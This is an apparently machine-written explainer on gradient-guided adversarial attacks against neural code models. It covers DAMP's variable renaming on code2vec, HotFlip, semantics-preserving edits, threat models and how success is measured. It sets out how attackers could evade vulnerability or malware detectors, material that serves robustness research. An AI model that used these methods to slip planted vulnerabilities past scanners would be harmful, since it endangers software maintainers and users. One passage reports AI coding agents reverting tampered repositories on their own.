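# Gradient-guided adversarial attacks on source-code models

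## Code models, program edits and attacker access

In a gradient-guided adversarial attack on a source-code model, the attacker edits a program without changing what it does, to try to make a neural network answer wrongly about it. The attacker uses the network's derivatives to help choose the edit. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) gives a much-used example with code2vec, a network that predicts the name of a Java method (a function inside a class) from its body. For a short method that sorts an array of integers, code2vec predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming one variable from `array` to `ttypes` left the method's behavior unchanged but changed the prediction to "contains", with a probability of 99.97%.

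Other edits to the same method led to different wrong predictions. Replacing `array` with `mstyleids` produced "get" (99.99%), and replacing it with `possiblematches` produced "indexOf" (86.99%). Adding a single unused declaration, `int upperhexdigits`, without renaming anything, produced "escape" (100%). A method edited in this way is called an adversarial program. Yefet and colleagues chose each wrong prediction in advance and searched for an edit that would produce it, which makes these targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack, any wrong prediction will do.

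### What code models predict, and from what

Code models are neural networks that take source code as input and predict something about it. In the example, the task is method-name prediction, which many papers call code summarization, and code2vec chooses among about 200,000 possible names. Much of the attack literature uses this task, probably in part because methods in public repositories already have names that can serve as the correct answers.

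In the variable-misuse task, the model is given a program with one variable blanked out and must choose which variable in scope belongs there. If its choice differs from what the programmer wrote, the programmer may have made a mistake. In one of Yefet and colleagues' C# examples, the model correctly filled a blank with the field `DestinationType`. When they renamed the local variable `destination` in a different method to `scsqbhj`, the model switched to `SourceType`. Both fields have the same type, so the program still compiles with the wrong one.

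Defect detection means determining whether a function contains a bug, often a security vulnerability. Devign, a common test set, contains 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, 54% of them labelled non-vulnerable. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) lists twelve models with published scores on Devign. The best is right 69.29% of the time, so it misclassifies about three in ten functions even without an attack. Clone detection means determining whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and authorship attribution means identifying who wrote a piece of code.

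A neural network computes with numbers, so each of these systems first splits the program into pieces that it can represent as numbers. The simplest way is to treat the program like English text, as a sequence of tokens, often split further so that `upperHexDigits` becomes "upper", "hex" and "digits". Another way starts from the abstract syntax tree (AST) that a parser builds from the program. For the line `if (x > 0) y = false`, the inner nodes are the conditional, the comparison and the assignment, and the leaves are `x`, `0`, `y` and `false`. code2vec represents a method as a set of paths between leaves of its AST. Graph neural networks, which Yefet and colleagues attacked on the variable-misuse task, treat the pieces of the program as nodes connected by edges, and each node repeatedly combines its own state with messages from its neighbours.

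How a small edit changes the input depends on the input format. `array` occurs nine times in the sorting method, so renaming it changes nine tokens, and in code2vec it changes every path that starts or ends at one of them. The format also limits which names are useful to an attacker. code2vec has a fixed vocabulary of variable names from its training data, which includes `ttypes`. The graph networks build each name from its characters, so an attacker can use any string, which is why an attack could produce `scsqbhj`.

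### Embeddings, losses and the two gradients

Each token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The embeddings are the rows of a table, and when the input contains the token `array`, the model looks up that token's row. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on those numbers, which produces a probability for each possible answer.

A loss function turns the probabilities into a single number for how wrong the model is. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

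$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the program, $y$ is the correct answer and $\theta$ is the set of model weights. For the original sorting method, the loss is $-\ln 0.9854$, or about 0.015. After the renaming, the model assigns 99.97% of the probability to "contains", which leaves at most about 0.03% for "sort", so the loss on the correct answer is at least about 8.

Training lowers this number. The gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta J$, gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to raise the loss, and training takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

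$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x, y)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. An attacker leaves the weights exactly as they are and differentiates with respect to the input instead. $\nabla_x J$ describes how the loss would respond if the program were slightly different. The untargeted attacker follows it uphill, away from the correct answer. The targeted attacker puts the desired wrong answer in the place of $y$ and goes downhill.

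With an image this is easy, because a pixel can become a little brighter. There is nothing halfway between `array` and `ttypes`. As Yefet and colleagues point out, the network receives a token as a row number in the embedding table, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a row number is zero almost everywhere. The way round is to write the token as a one-hot vector $v$, which has a 1 at the token's own position in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding table $E$ by this vector picks out the same row as before, $e = E^\top v$, but now the input consists of ordinary numbers, and

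$$\nabla_v J = E \, \nabla_e J$$

has one entry for every name in the vocabulary. Each entry scores a possible replacement. DAMP, the method with which Yefet and colleagues found `ttypes`, works from these scores. They are only first-order estimates, meaning that they treat the loss as a straight line. A derivative describes a tiny step, while swapping one name for another is a full jump, so an attacker still has to run the model on the edited program to see whether the answer changed.

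### Edits that leave the program's behaviour alone

All of this assumes that the edit really is harmless to the program. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models*, write the requirement down formally. An edited program $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$ if it obeys the rules of the language and if

$$E(i \mid x') = E(i \mid x) \ \text{ for every input } i, \qquad \arg\max f(x') \neq y_{\text{true}}$$

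where $E(i \mid x)$ (no relation to the embedding table) is what the program outputs on input $i$, and $f$ is the model. An edit that meets the first condition is a semantics-preserving transformation. Most work in the area uses such edits: in the systematic review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), the vast majority of the primary studies do.

Whether an edit preserves a program's behavior depends partly on what counts as output. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition. On every input, the edited program must return the same value or raise the same exception as the original, and produce the same externally observable effects. If either version halts, the other must too. Renaming a local variable in Java meets this standard as long as the new name does not collide with an existing one, which Yefet and colleagues checked for. Several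 other popular edits are harder to defend by this standard.

*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states that printing an arbitrary string does not change a program's semantics "in any way", and *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) includes print insertion among its eight semantics-preserving transformations. Under the strict definition, inserting a print statement does not preserve semantics, because printed text is an observable effect and an extra line can break another program that parses the output. A looser reading that ignores logging fits the motivating example in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' paper, in which a developer adds logging lines to a method and code2seq, a relative of code2vec, changes its prediction from "indexOfTarget" to "search".

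The choice of reading affects the results. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked code2seq with each of eight transformations separately, inserting print statements caused the largest drop, 10.2 points in F1 (an accuracy score out of 100, explained below). Renaming a local variable, a transformation nobody disputes, lowered F1 by 2.5 points.

Renaming a field can break a Java program that uses reflection to look up the field at run time by its name as a string. Libraries that serialize objects, i.e. write them to a file or a network message, often use the field names as labels, so after a renaming the program may be unable to load its old files. A more basic problem is that each data point in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' datasets is a single method, while a Java field is declared in the surrounding class. Changing `this.size` inside one method is harmless only if the declaration and every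 other use change too.

Renaming parameters is safer in Java than in Python, where callers can pass arguments by name. If an attacker renames the `timeout` parameter of `connect`, a call such as `connect(timeout=5)` raises an error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues renamed parameters in both languages.

Hort and colleagues found that ordinary implementations go wrong too. They collected 94 different transformations from 28 publications and implemented 39 of them using code that four of the publications had shared. They then applied each one to functions from Devign and inspected up to 20 of the results by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. The four code bases work on C or C++ and don't include those of Yefet, Srikant and Ramakrishnan, which handle other languages, so the finding doesn't show that any particular gradient attack is flawed. It does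 mean that the claim "semantics-preserving" needs checking in each paper.

Mahmud and colleagues checked whether their 14 transformations preserve behaviour by applying each one at every possible place in three Python projects and running the projects' own test suites, about 43,000 tests in all. Every test kept its outcome. They note that this does not prove behaviour is preserved, because tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Their transformations do not include print insertion or field renaming, and the only variables they rename are local ones that are safe to rename.

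### Why "imperceptible" does not carry over

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where the attacker changes pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. The size of the change serves as a natural budget for the attack. Code has no equivalent because, as Yefet and colleagues put it, "every change is perceptible in code". If an attack renames `array` to `ttypes`, a reviewer who compares the two versions of the file will see each replacement.

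Srikant and colleagues say the requirement is stricter for programs than for images, since a change has to escape human attention and also preserve the program's function. They regard a small number of renamings as meeting it, which seems optimistic for a name like `scsqbhj`. Instead of imperceptibility, the field requires that edits preserve behaviour and caps their number. Yefet and colleagues allow one renamed variable or one added declaration, while Srikant and colleagues allow changes at up to $k$ sites, which are places in the program where a transformation can apply. One bizarre name can stand out more than ten bland ones, and neither cap measures whether a reader would notice the edits.

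How much that matters depends on who reads the code. An automated pipeline may have no human reader, but current models can also notice tampering. Mahmud and colleagues planted decoys, pieces of dead code containing words from the bug report, in repositories that AI coding agents were meant to repair. When they planted too many, the agents frequently detected the tampering and restored the original repository, so the researchers had to cap the number of affected files.

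### What the attacker can see

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses the security term "threat model" for the assumptions about what an adversary knows and can do. It separates evasion attacks from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data or process, and from privacy attacks, which extract information. Renaming `array` is an evasion attack because the model is already trained and the attacker controls only the input program.

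An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The model's developers always have this access, so the same techniques suit developers testing their own systems. Everyone else has it when the developers publish the weights. Of the twelve Devign models that Hort and colleagues list, nine had public pre-trained weights, but only the VulBERTa and PLBART models had public fine-tuned weights, meaning those produced by the final training on the detection task. Computing the exact gradient of a working detector requires the fine-tuned weights, because the pre-trained weights only provide a similar network.

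With query-only access, also called black-box access, the attacker can submit programs and see the model's answers. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can see that an edit lowered the probability of "vulnerable" from 98% to 91% and keep editing from there. A customer of a hosted model that reports scores would have this kind of access. Other services return only a label, so the attacker learns nothing from an edit until the label changes. This is the only access available to a contributor to a software project whose automated checks just accept or reject a change.

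Pan and colleagues do not separate the two grades. They consider query-only attacks more realistic and white-box attacks limited in practice, because models usually run on someone else's machine. Yefet and colleagues had already answered this objection by noting that an attacker can query the target, train a surrogate model to imitate it, and compute the gradients on the surrogate. The labels can also mislead. Pan and colleagues' table of attacks lists the one by Srikant and colleagues as black-box, although the same row describes it as projected gradient descent, and the algorithm differentiates the loss of the target model itself.

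### Why anyone would do this

An attacker gains little by making a model predict the wrong name for a method. Method-name prediction is mostly a proxy for tasks where a wrong answer would benefit someone.

The clearest case is a detector that decides which code is accepted. A malicious contributor to an open-source project could plant a vulnerability and change a few names until the scanner passes the function. Someone spreading malware could evade a malware classifier in the same way. Srikant and colleagues mention that an attacker might disguise open-source code so that a license-compliance tool allows it into a company's proprietary code base. Programmers who want to stay anonymous have a motive to defeat authorship attribution. Yefet and colleagues suggest that code could be written to make a neural search engine rank a particular library too high, for commercial gain.

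In most of these cases the attacker wants one specific wrong answer, such as "benign". Any successful untargeted attack produces that answer when the model has only two labels, but not necessarily when it chooses among 200,000 method names. Results for targeted and untargeted attacks can then differ widely.

Robustness to small edits also matters when there is no attacker. A developer who uses a model to explain unfamiliar code should not get a different explanation because a colleague added a log line. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports that even state-of-the-art proprietary models were substantially unstable under such edits when asked to predict a program's output.

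### Counting success

Yefet and colleagues report "robustness", the share of originally correct predictions that survive the attack. Under untargeted renaming, code2vec's robustness was 6.00%, so the attack succeeded on 94% of the methods. Many other papers report the attack success rate directly, which for an untargeted attack, counted per example, is 100% minus the robustness.

A method name usually consists of several subtokens, though, and researchers can count changed subtokens instead of changed names. If an attack changes the model's prediction from "indexOfTarget" to "indexOfItem", it has succeeded on that example, but only one of the three subtokens has changed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead measure the fall in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the predicted name is right) and recall (how much of the right name the model predicted). The F1 score of one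 of their models, a sequence-to-sequence network that reads plain subtokens, fell from 37.8 to 23.3 on a Java dataset.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a model names 100 methods, each with a three-part name, and gets 50 names entirely right and 50 entirely wrong. An attack then makes one part wrong in 45 of the 50 correct names and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
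|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 of 50 correct names survive | 10% |
| Success rate per example | 45 of 50 correct names spoiled | 90% |
| Success rate per output token | 45 of 150 correct parts spoiled | 30% |
| Fall in F1 | from 50 to 35 | 15 points |

The same attack looks severe in some rows and moderate in others, partly because the starting points differ. Yefet and colleagues kept only methods that code2vec had named correctly, so their accuracy before the attack is 100% by construction, whereas an F1 of 37.8 already includes the model's ordinary mistakes.

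Two figures that are both called robustness may not be comparable. In targeted attacks, Yefet and colleagues count the model as robust whenever it avoids the attacker's chosen answer, even if it gives another wrong one. The robustness of 78.27% against attacks aiming for the name "size" therefore does not mean that 78.27% of the predictions stayed correct. The number of possible answers also affects the comparison. One of the graph networks kept 57.99% of its correct predictions under untargeted attack, compared with 6.00% for code2vec. Yefet and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the graph network choosing among only two to five variables.

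A changed prediction can be a correction. Hort and colleagues applied their 16 surviving transformations without an attacker guiding the choice, and the predictions of VulBERTa and PLBART changed in 49% of cases, split almost evenly between the two directions. Both models are right less than two thirds of the time on Devign, so many of those changes must have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

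Coding agents work through many steps and may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so a single changed outcome is very weak evidence that an edit had an effect. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 randomly edited variants, and compared the shares of tasks solved. Across 54 repair tasks and 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, the average loss was at most 6.7 percentage points and was statistically significant in six combinations. They deliberately chose the edits without feedback from the model, and treat the result as a lower bound on what an attacker with such feedback could do.

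## How a gradient picks a new variable name

An attacker who wants to rename `array` in the sorting method can choose from code2vec's vocabulary, which has room for 1,301,136 tokens. By default, the code that Yefet and colleagues released limits the choice to 100,000 of them. Trying every one would mean running the model 100,000 times for a single variable. Their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), instead computes a gradient, uses it to rank all the names at once, and runs the model only on the best few.

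### From a row number to a one-hot vector

The loss has no useful derivative with respect to a name's row number in the embedding table, because row numbers are whole numbers with no rows between them. Neighbouring rows can also hold unrelated names, so comparing the loss for two of them doesn't help predict the loss for a third.

The one-hot vector solves this problem because its entries can take values between 0 and 1. In a vocabulary of three names, $v = (1, 0, 0)$ selects the first row of the table, and $v = (0.9, 0.1, 0)$ produces nine tenths of the first row plus one tenth of the second. No program contains such a blend, but the network can still compute a loss for it, and that loss changes smoothly as weight shifts from one name to the other.

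Yefet and colleagues note that implementations usually don't use one-hot vectors, since looking up a row of the embedding table by its index gives the same result. An attacker can either add the one-hot vectors back or compute the gradient at the embedding and multiply it by the table. Both methods give the same scores.

### One score for every name

A variable usually occurs several times, and a renaming has to change all the occurrences together. Let $P$ be the set of places where the variable enters the model, $e_p$ the embedding at place $p$, and $g_p = \nabla_{e_p} J$ the gradient of the loss there. All the places share one one-hot vector, so $e_p = E^\top v$ for each of them. Writing $E_j$ for the row of name $j$, the chain rule gives

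$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{p \in P} E_j \cdot g_p = E_j \cdot g, \qquad g = \sum_{p \in P} g_p$$

The score of a name is therefore the dot product of its embedding with the summed gradient. Replacing the old name $i$ with $j$ lowers entry $i$ of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises entry $j$ from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

$$\Delta J \approx (E_j - E_i) \cdot g$$

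The term $E_i \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate. It affects the size of the estimate but not the ranking.

The sum over occurrences matters because a name can help the attacker in one place and hurt in another. Suppose a variable occurs twice, with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.9, 0.2)$. A name that shifts the embedding by $(1, 0)$ has an estimated gain of 1 at the first occurrence but loses 0.9 at the second, for a total of 0.1. A name that shifts the embedding by $(0, 1)$ gains nothing at the first occurrence and 0.2 at the second, so it is the better choice. In code2vec, the sum has more terms than the variable has occurrences, because the model looks up the variable's embedding separately for every syntax-tree path that starts or ends at the variable.

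Scoring the whole list of names takes little compute. With the released settings, which use 128-number embeddings and 100,000 names, it takes one forward pass, one backward pass and 12.8 million multiplications.

### HotFlip, the method for text

The idea came from work on ordinary text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four categories. In one story about Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the prediction from World news (57%) to Sci/Tech (95%). Their estimate for changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ at some position is the difference between two entries of the one-hot gradient:

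$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

This is the formula above with letters instead of names and a single occurrence. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every letter at every position. Without gradients, an attacker would have to run the classifier once for each possible change.

For attacks that need several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts at each step and computes a new gradient for each. This made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the stories, each with a confidence of at least 0.9. A greedy search, which keeps only one text at each step, did worse.

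The same method did badly on whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes its meaning, so a changed prediction would be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to have the same part of speech and an embedding close to the old one's, and they ruled out common function words. Under those rules they found only 41 adversarial reviews with one or two changed words, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. Variable names don't need these rules because a Java program still works whether its parameter is called `array` or `ttypes`. The attacker can therefore use whichever name scores best, however odd it looks.

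HotFlip's gradient estimate also works for targeted attacks, in which the attacker uses the loss for a chosen wrong answer and tries to lower it. Yefet and colleagues write that techniques like HotFlip allow only untargeted attacks, but this describes how Ebrahimi and colleagues used the method more than a limit of the mathematics. DAMP adds the targeted version, the sum over all occurrences of a variable, and the checks that keep the program valid.

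Recent papers still use HotFlip's estimate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find the tokens in a language model's written reasoning whose replacement would most harm another model trained on that text. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dot product, summed over an identifier's occurrences, for models that match code to a search query.

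### Moving the embedding instead

The attacker can also move the old name's embedding a step along the gradient, as if it were a pixel value, and pick the name whose embedding is nearest to the new point. Yang and colleagues list this as one of the two main gradient-based approaches for code.

The two methods are closer than they look. In a targeted attack, the moved point is $E_i - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ now comes from the loss for the attacker's chosen answer. Its squared distance from the embedding of name $j$ is

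$$\|E_j - E_i + \eta g\|^2 = \|E_j - E_i\|^2 + 2\eta\,(E_j - E_i) \cdot g + \eta^2 \|g\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every name. Dividing the rest by $2\eta$ shows that the nearest neighbour is the name with the lowest value of

$$(E_j - E_i) \cdot g + \frac{\|E_j - E_i\|^2}{2\eta}$$

which is the first-order estimate plus a penalty for distance. With a small step the penalty dominates and the nearest name is the old one. As the step grows, the penalty fades and the ranking approaches that of the one-hot gradient.

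Yefet and colleagues object that moving the embedding is not guaranteed to follow the gradient in the best way, whereas the one-hot gradient gives the best name directly. But that name is best only according to a linear estimate, which tends to be least reliable for embeddings far from the starting point, so a penalty on distance could be useful. Yefet and colleagues did not include the nearest-neighbour method among their baselines, so their experiments do not show which method is better for code.

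The one-hot score is biased towards names with long embeddings, because a dot product grows with the length of the vector. This bias may help the attacker, since *STRATA* (2020) reports that in code2seq the length of a token's embedding correlates strongly with the effect the token can have as a replacement variable name.

### DAMP step by step

The attack begins with a program, a variable and, in the targeted case, a wrong answer $y_{bad}$. Writing $\bar v$ for the one-hot vector of the current name, the targeted update is

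$$v' = \bar v - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar v} J(\theta, x, y_{bad})$$

and the untargeted update is

$$v' = \bar v + \eta \, \nabla_{\bar v} J(\theta, x, y)$$

The two differ in the label as well as the sign. In either case, $v'$ is no longer one-hot. Its entries can be negative and need not add up to 1, so it is safer to read them as scores for the names, although Yefet and colleagues call $v'$ a distribution. The attacker picks the name with the highest score (the argmax).

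Before the update, the old name's entry is 1 and every other name's entry is 0, so a new name overtakes the old one only if $\eta$ times its estimated improvement is more than 1. With a step size of 0.001, which is typical in training, the estimated improvement would have to exceed 1,000, so the argmax would almost always return the old name. An attacker therefore has to choose a large $\eta$ or leave out the old name and rank the others by the gradient alone. The step size doesn't affect the order of the new names.

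The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient for the current program, and score every name.
2. Take the $k$ best names, where $k$ is the *width* of the search, and reject any that the program already uses for another variable.
3. Rename the variable to each remaining candidate and run the model on the result.
4. Stop if a candidate produces the chosen wrong answer or, in an untargeted attack, any wrong answer.
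5. Otherwise compute a new gradient for each renamed program and repeat, up to a maximum number of rounds called the *depth*.

The collision check in step 2 keeps the renaming from breaking the program. The sorting method already has a local variable `temp`, so if the attack renamed `array` to `temp`, the Java compiler would reject the method. In Python, a similar mistake could leave a program that runs but does something different. Step 3 is needed because the gradient gives only an estimate.

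Yefet and colleagues search breadth-first, checking all the candidates in one round before starting the next. For code2vec they used a width and depth of 2, so the first round has two candidates and the second has four. The attack therefore tests at most six renamed programs and computes at most three gradients. They report that a search takes a few seconds at most. Every round renames the same variable, so the final program differs from the original in only one name.

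The search can fail even if the attacker computes everything correctly. A neural network's loss has many local maxima and minima, so repeated steps may not reach a name that works. For some methods and target predictions, the vocabulary may not contain such a name.

DAMP can attack without changing existing code by adding an unused variable declaration, such as `int upperhexdigits`. It starts with a random name and improves it the same way as before. Yefet and colleagues always put the declaration at the end of the method, after finding in preliminary experiments that other positions worked about equally well. They acknowledge that a tool could remove unused variables before the code reaches the model, but reply that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. That is true of dead code as a whole, but a linter can easily spot an unused local variable.

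The graph networks have no table of whole names, so for them DAMP takes the gradient with respect to each character's one-hot vector, as HotFlip does. For example, it renames `builder` to `bzodhi` and `source` to `ebwhajqa`. The changes in length are consistent with HotFlip, which treats inserting or deleting a letter as a series of flips that shifts the rest of the word. If an attack changes several characters in one round, the estimate adds their separate effects and leaves out any interaction between them.

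### What the chosen names look like

Many of the names that DAMP found for code2vec make some sense to a human reader. In a method that counts how often a string occurs in a list, renaming the list to `orderedlist` changed the prediction from "count" to "sort", and renaming the search string to `thisentry` changed it to "contains" with a probability of 99.99%. The name `upperhexdigits` produced "escape" in two methods, once as an unused declaration and once as the new name of a loop variable. Code that escapes special characters often writes them as hexadecimal digits, so that name probably appeared mostly in such methods in the training data. The gradient seems to pick out associations like these that the model learned in training.

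Other renamings are harder to explain. Changing `txt` to `claimed` in a short method that escapes HTML characters made the model predict "done" (77.68%), and it isn't obvious why `ttypes` should lead to "contains".

### A case where the estimate ranks the names wrongly

A toy model shows why the attack tests more than one candidate. Suppose that each name has an embedding of two numbers, $(a, b)$, and that the model computes a score

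$$s = 2a - b^2$$

The model gives the correct label if $s$ is positive and the wrong one if $s$ is negative. The loss is $J = \ln(1 + e^{-s})$, the cross-entropy for a model with two labels.

The variable is called `total`, with the embedding $(1, 0)$. Its score is 2 and its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.127$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $-1/(1 + e^{s})$, which is $-0.119$ at $s = 2$. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $a$ is 2, and with respect to $b$ it is $-2b$, which is zero here because $b = 0$. The gradient is therefore $(-0.238, 0)$.

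An untargeted attacker can rename `total` to `sum`, with the embedding $(0.2, 0)$, or to `tmp`, with the embedding $(0.5, 2)$. Choosing `sum` changes the embedding by $(-0.8, 0)$, so the estimated rise in loss is $0.8 \times 0.238 = 0.191$. Choosing `tmp` changes it by $(-0.5, 2)$, so the estimated rise is $0.5 \times 0.238 + 2 \times 0 = 0.119$.

| New name | Embedding | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss | Score $s$ | Label |
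|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sum` | (0.2, 0) | 0.191 | 0.386 | 0.4 | still correct |
| `tmp` | (0.5, 2) | 0.119 | 2.922 | −3 | wrong |

The gradient ranks `sum` above `tmp`, although `tmp` raises the loss more than seven times as much and is the only name that flips the label. A one-round attack with a width of 1 tests only `sum` and fails, but with a width of 2 it also tests `tmp` and succeeds.

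The mistake comes from the term $-b^2$, which is flat at $b = 0$. The estimate therefore predicts no change in this term when $b$ moves from 0 to 2, but the move actually lowers the score by 4. An estimate that included curvature (the second derivatives) would rank the names correctly, with about 0.65 for `tmp` and 0.33 for `sum`. DAMP runs the model on a few of the top names instead, which takes less computation than second derivatives would.

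Moving the embedding to its nearest neighbour would not have made the attack succeed either. That method returns `total` for step sizes below about 1.7 and `sum` for larger ones, so it never returns `tmp`. DAMP's own update, taken literally, would return `total` for any step size below about 5.2.

A second round would not necessarily help. After the renaming to `sum`, $b$ is still zero and the gradient is $(-0.803, 0)$, so the estimated effect of switching to `tmp` is to lower the loss by 0.241. An attack that must choose a new name each round would still try `tmp` here, because only three names exist, but in a vocabulary of 100,000 many other names would usually have better estimates.

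### Results on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues attacked the code2vec model, as trained by its original developers, using Java methods from a test set of 300 GitHub projects. They left out methods with no local variables or parameters, which have nothing to rename. Under untargeted attack, code2vec kept 6.00% of its correct predictions when DAMP renamed a variable and 21.83% when DAMP could only add an unused declaration. The paper's table of defences gives the second figure as 22.83%, for what appears to be the same undefended model. Random names with the same number of tries left only 34.10% of correct predictions intact, so much of the damage does not depend on choosing the name well.

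Yefet and colleagues suggest that adding a declaration does less harm because it affects only a small part of the method, while renaming a variable changes every occurrence of it. This fits the derivation above, where each occurrence adds a term to the sum.

Yefet and colleagues presented DAMP at SPLASH in November 2020, with a headline success rate of up to 89% for targeted attacks. The 89% rate was for one of ten target names. The table converts the published robustness figures for all ten into success rates.

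| Target name | Success by renaming | Success by unused declaration |
|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 89.61% | 77.35% |
| `init` | 51.56% | 12.38% |
| `run` | 48.48% | 22.37% |
| `load` | 44.35% | 13.35% |
| `remove` | 36.85% | 19.98% |
| `add` | 31.40% | 6.25% |
| `value` | 23.25% | 1.67% |
| `size` | 21.73% | 4.04% |
| `isEmpty` | 20.96% | 12.37% |
| `clear` | 17.20% | 2.11% |
| Mean of the ten | 38.5% | 17.2% |

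`mergeFrom` scores far higher than the other targets. Without it, the mean falls to 32.9% for renaming and 10.5% for unused declarations. The name is common in Java code generated by Google's Protocol Buffers tool. Such code is very uniform, so a few variable names may appear almost exclusively in it. A simple count of how often each variable name appears with each method name does about as well on this target, which supports this explanation.

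I think the ten names also favour the attacker, because Yefet and colleagues chose them at random from names that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data. A model is less likely to predict a rare name, so forcing one could well be harder. Even so, a success rate of more than a third is high for an attack that can change only one variable and must produce one particular answer out of about 200,000.

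### Why the graph networks held up better

DAMP attacked two graph networks on the variable-misuse task. One was a gated graph neural network (GGNN), in which the message along an edge depends on the node that sends it. The other was GNN-FiLM, a later design in which the message also depends on the receiving node. The table again gives success rates. For code2vec, the targeted figure is the mean over the ten names.

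| Model | Rounds allowed (depth) | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 2 | 94.00% | 38.5% |
| GGNN | 3 | 42.01% | 31.00% |
| GNN-FiLM | 10 | 16.45% | 12.38% |

GNN-FiLM kept 83.55% of its correct predictions under untargeted attack, despite the deeper search. Yefet and colleagues offer several explanations for these gaps but did not run experiments to distinguish between them.

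One difference between the tasks is that code2vec has far more possible answers than GGNN. This makes an untargeted attack on code2vec easier, because there are more ways to be wrong, but it should make a targeted attack harder. Code2vec is 52 points more vulnerable than GGNN to untargeted attacks, but only 7.5 points more vulnerable to targeted ones. The difference in tasks may therefore explain a good part of the untargeted gap, though the comparison doesn't show how much.

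Another explanation is depth, since code2vec is a shallow network, while GGNN passes messages between nodes in 6 layers and GNN-FiLM in 10. Yefet and colleagues also argue that code2vec's size makes its loss more complex and the model easier to attack. It has about 350 million trainable weights, against 1.6 million and 11.5 million for the graph networks. I think this is the weakest of the three explanations, because the table of token embeddings alone accounts for up to 167 million weights with the released settings, and when Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec with a vocabulary of only 10,000 names, it still kept just 6.56% of its predictions under attack.

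The attacks also differed in which variables they could rename. On the graph networks, DAMP always renamed a variable that was neither the correct answer nor the attacker's target, and this variable was sometimes in a different method from the blank. In code2vec, the renamed variable is inside the method whose name the model predicts. One would expect an edit further from the point of prediction to have a weaker effect.

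Yefet and colleagues hypothesise that the gap between the two graph networks arises because GNN-FiLM's message design makes its predictions harder to change through a single node. They add that GNN-FiLM may rely more on program structure, and GGNN more on names. They leave the question to future work.

### The same score on a current tokenizer

In code2vec, a variable name is a single entry in the vocabulary. Current models usually split names into pieces and sometimes attach punctuation or a space to a piece. Wang and colleagues encountered this with OASIS, a code-search model with 1.5 billion weights. One occurrence of the variable `query` had an opening bracket attached to its token, and another had a leading space. The two tokens have different embeddings, so a single one-hot vector cannot represent both. Their attack has to find a matching pair of replacements, such as `number` with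 the bracket and `number` with the space, to keep the name consistent throughout the program.

Wang and colleagues' attack also renames many identifiers at once, and two variables may have the same best replacement. They therefore use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items from two lists, to find the set of distinct replacements with the highest total score. Adding the scores relies on the straight-line assumption again, because it treats the effect of each renaming as independent of the others.

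The raw gradient still tends to select strange names. In one example from Wang and colleagues, it replaced `hdu_data` with `getToElasticsearchgpu`. They therefore accept only replacements that keep the original's naming style, with at least as many underscores or capital letters. On CodeT5+ (110 million weights), this filter only reduced the average gain in similarity between the code and the query from 39.48 to 38.86 points on a 100-point scale, so several names near the top of the ranking must work nearly as well as the best one.

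Wang and colleagues also adapted DAMP, a 2019 method, to code search and ran it on OASIS. It increased the similarity for 978 of 1,000 query-code pairs, by 10.45 points on average. On the same dataset, OASIS scored correct snippets an average of 21.40 points higher than irrelevant ones, so DAMP's gain was about half that gap. Their own attack, computed on CodeT5+ and then tried on OASIS, gained 18.66 points, but it also favors names that resemble words in the query, so the difference between the two gains does not measure how well each attack uses the gradient.

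## How gradients guide syntax-tree transformations

The one-hot gradient can rank 100,000 names because they all fit into the same place in the program. A structural edit usually has no such fixed place. Take the conversion of

`for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];`

into

`int i = 0; while (i < n) { total += a[i]; i++; }`

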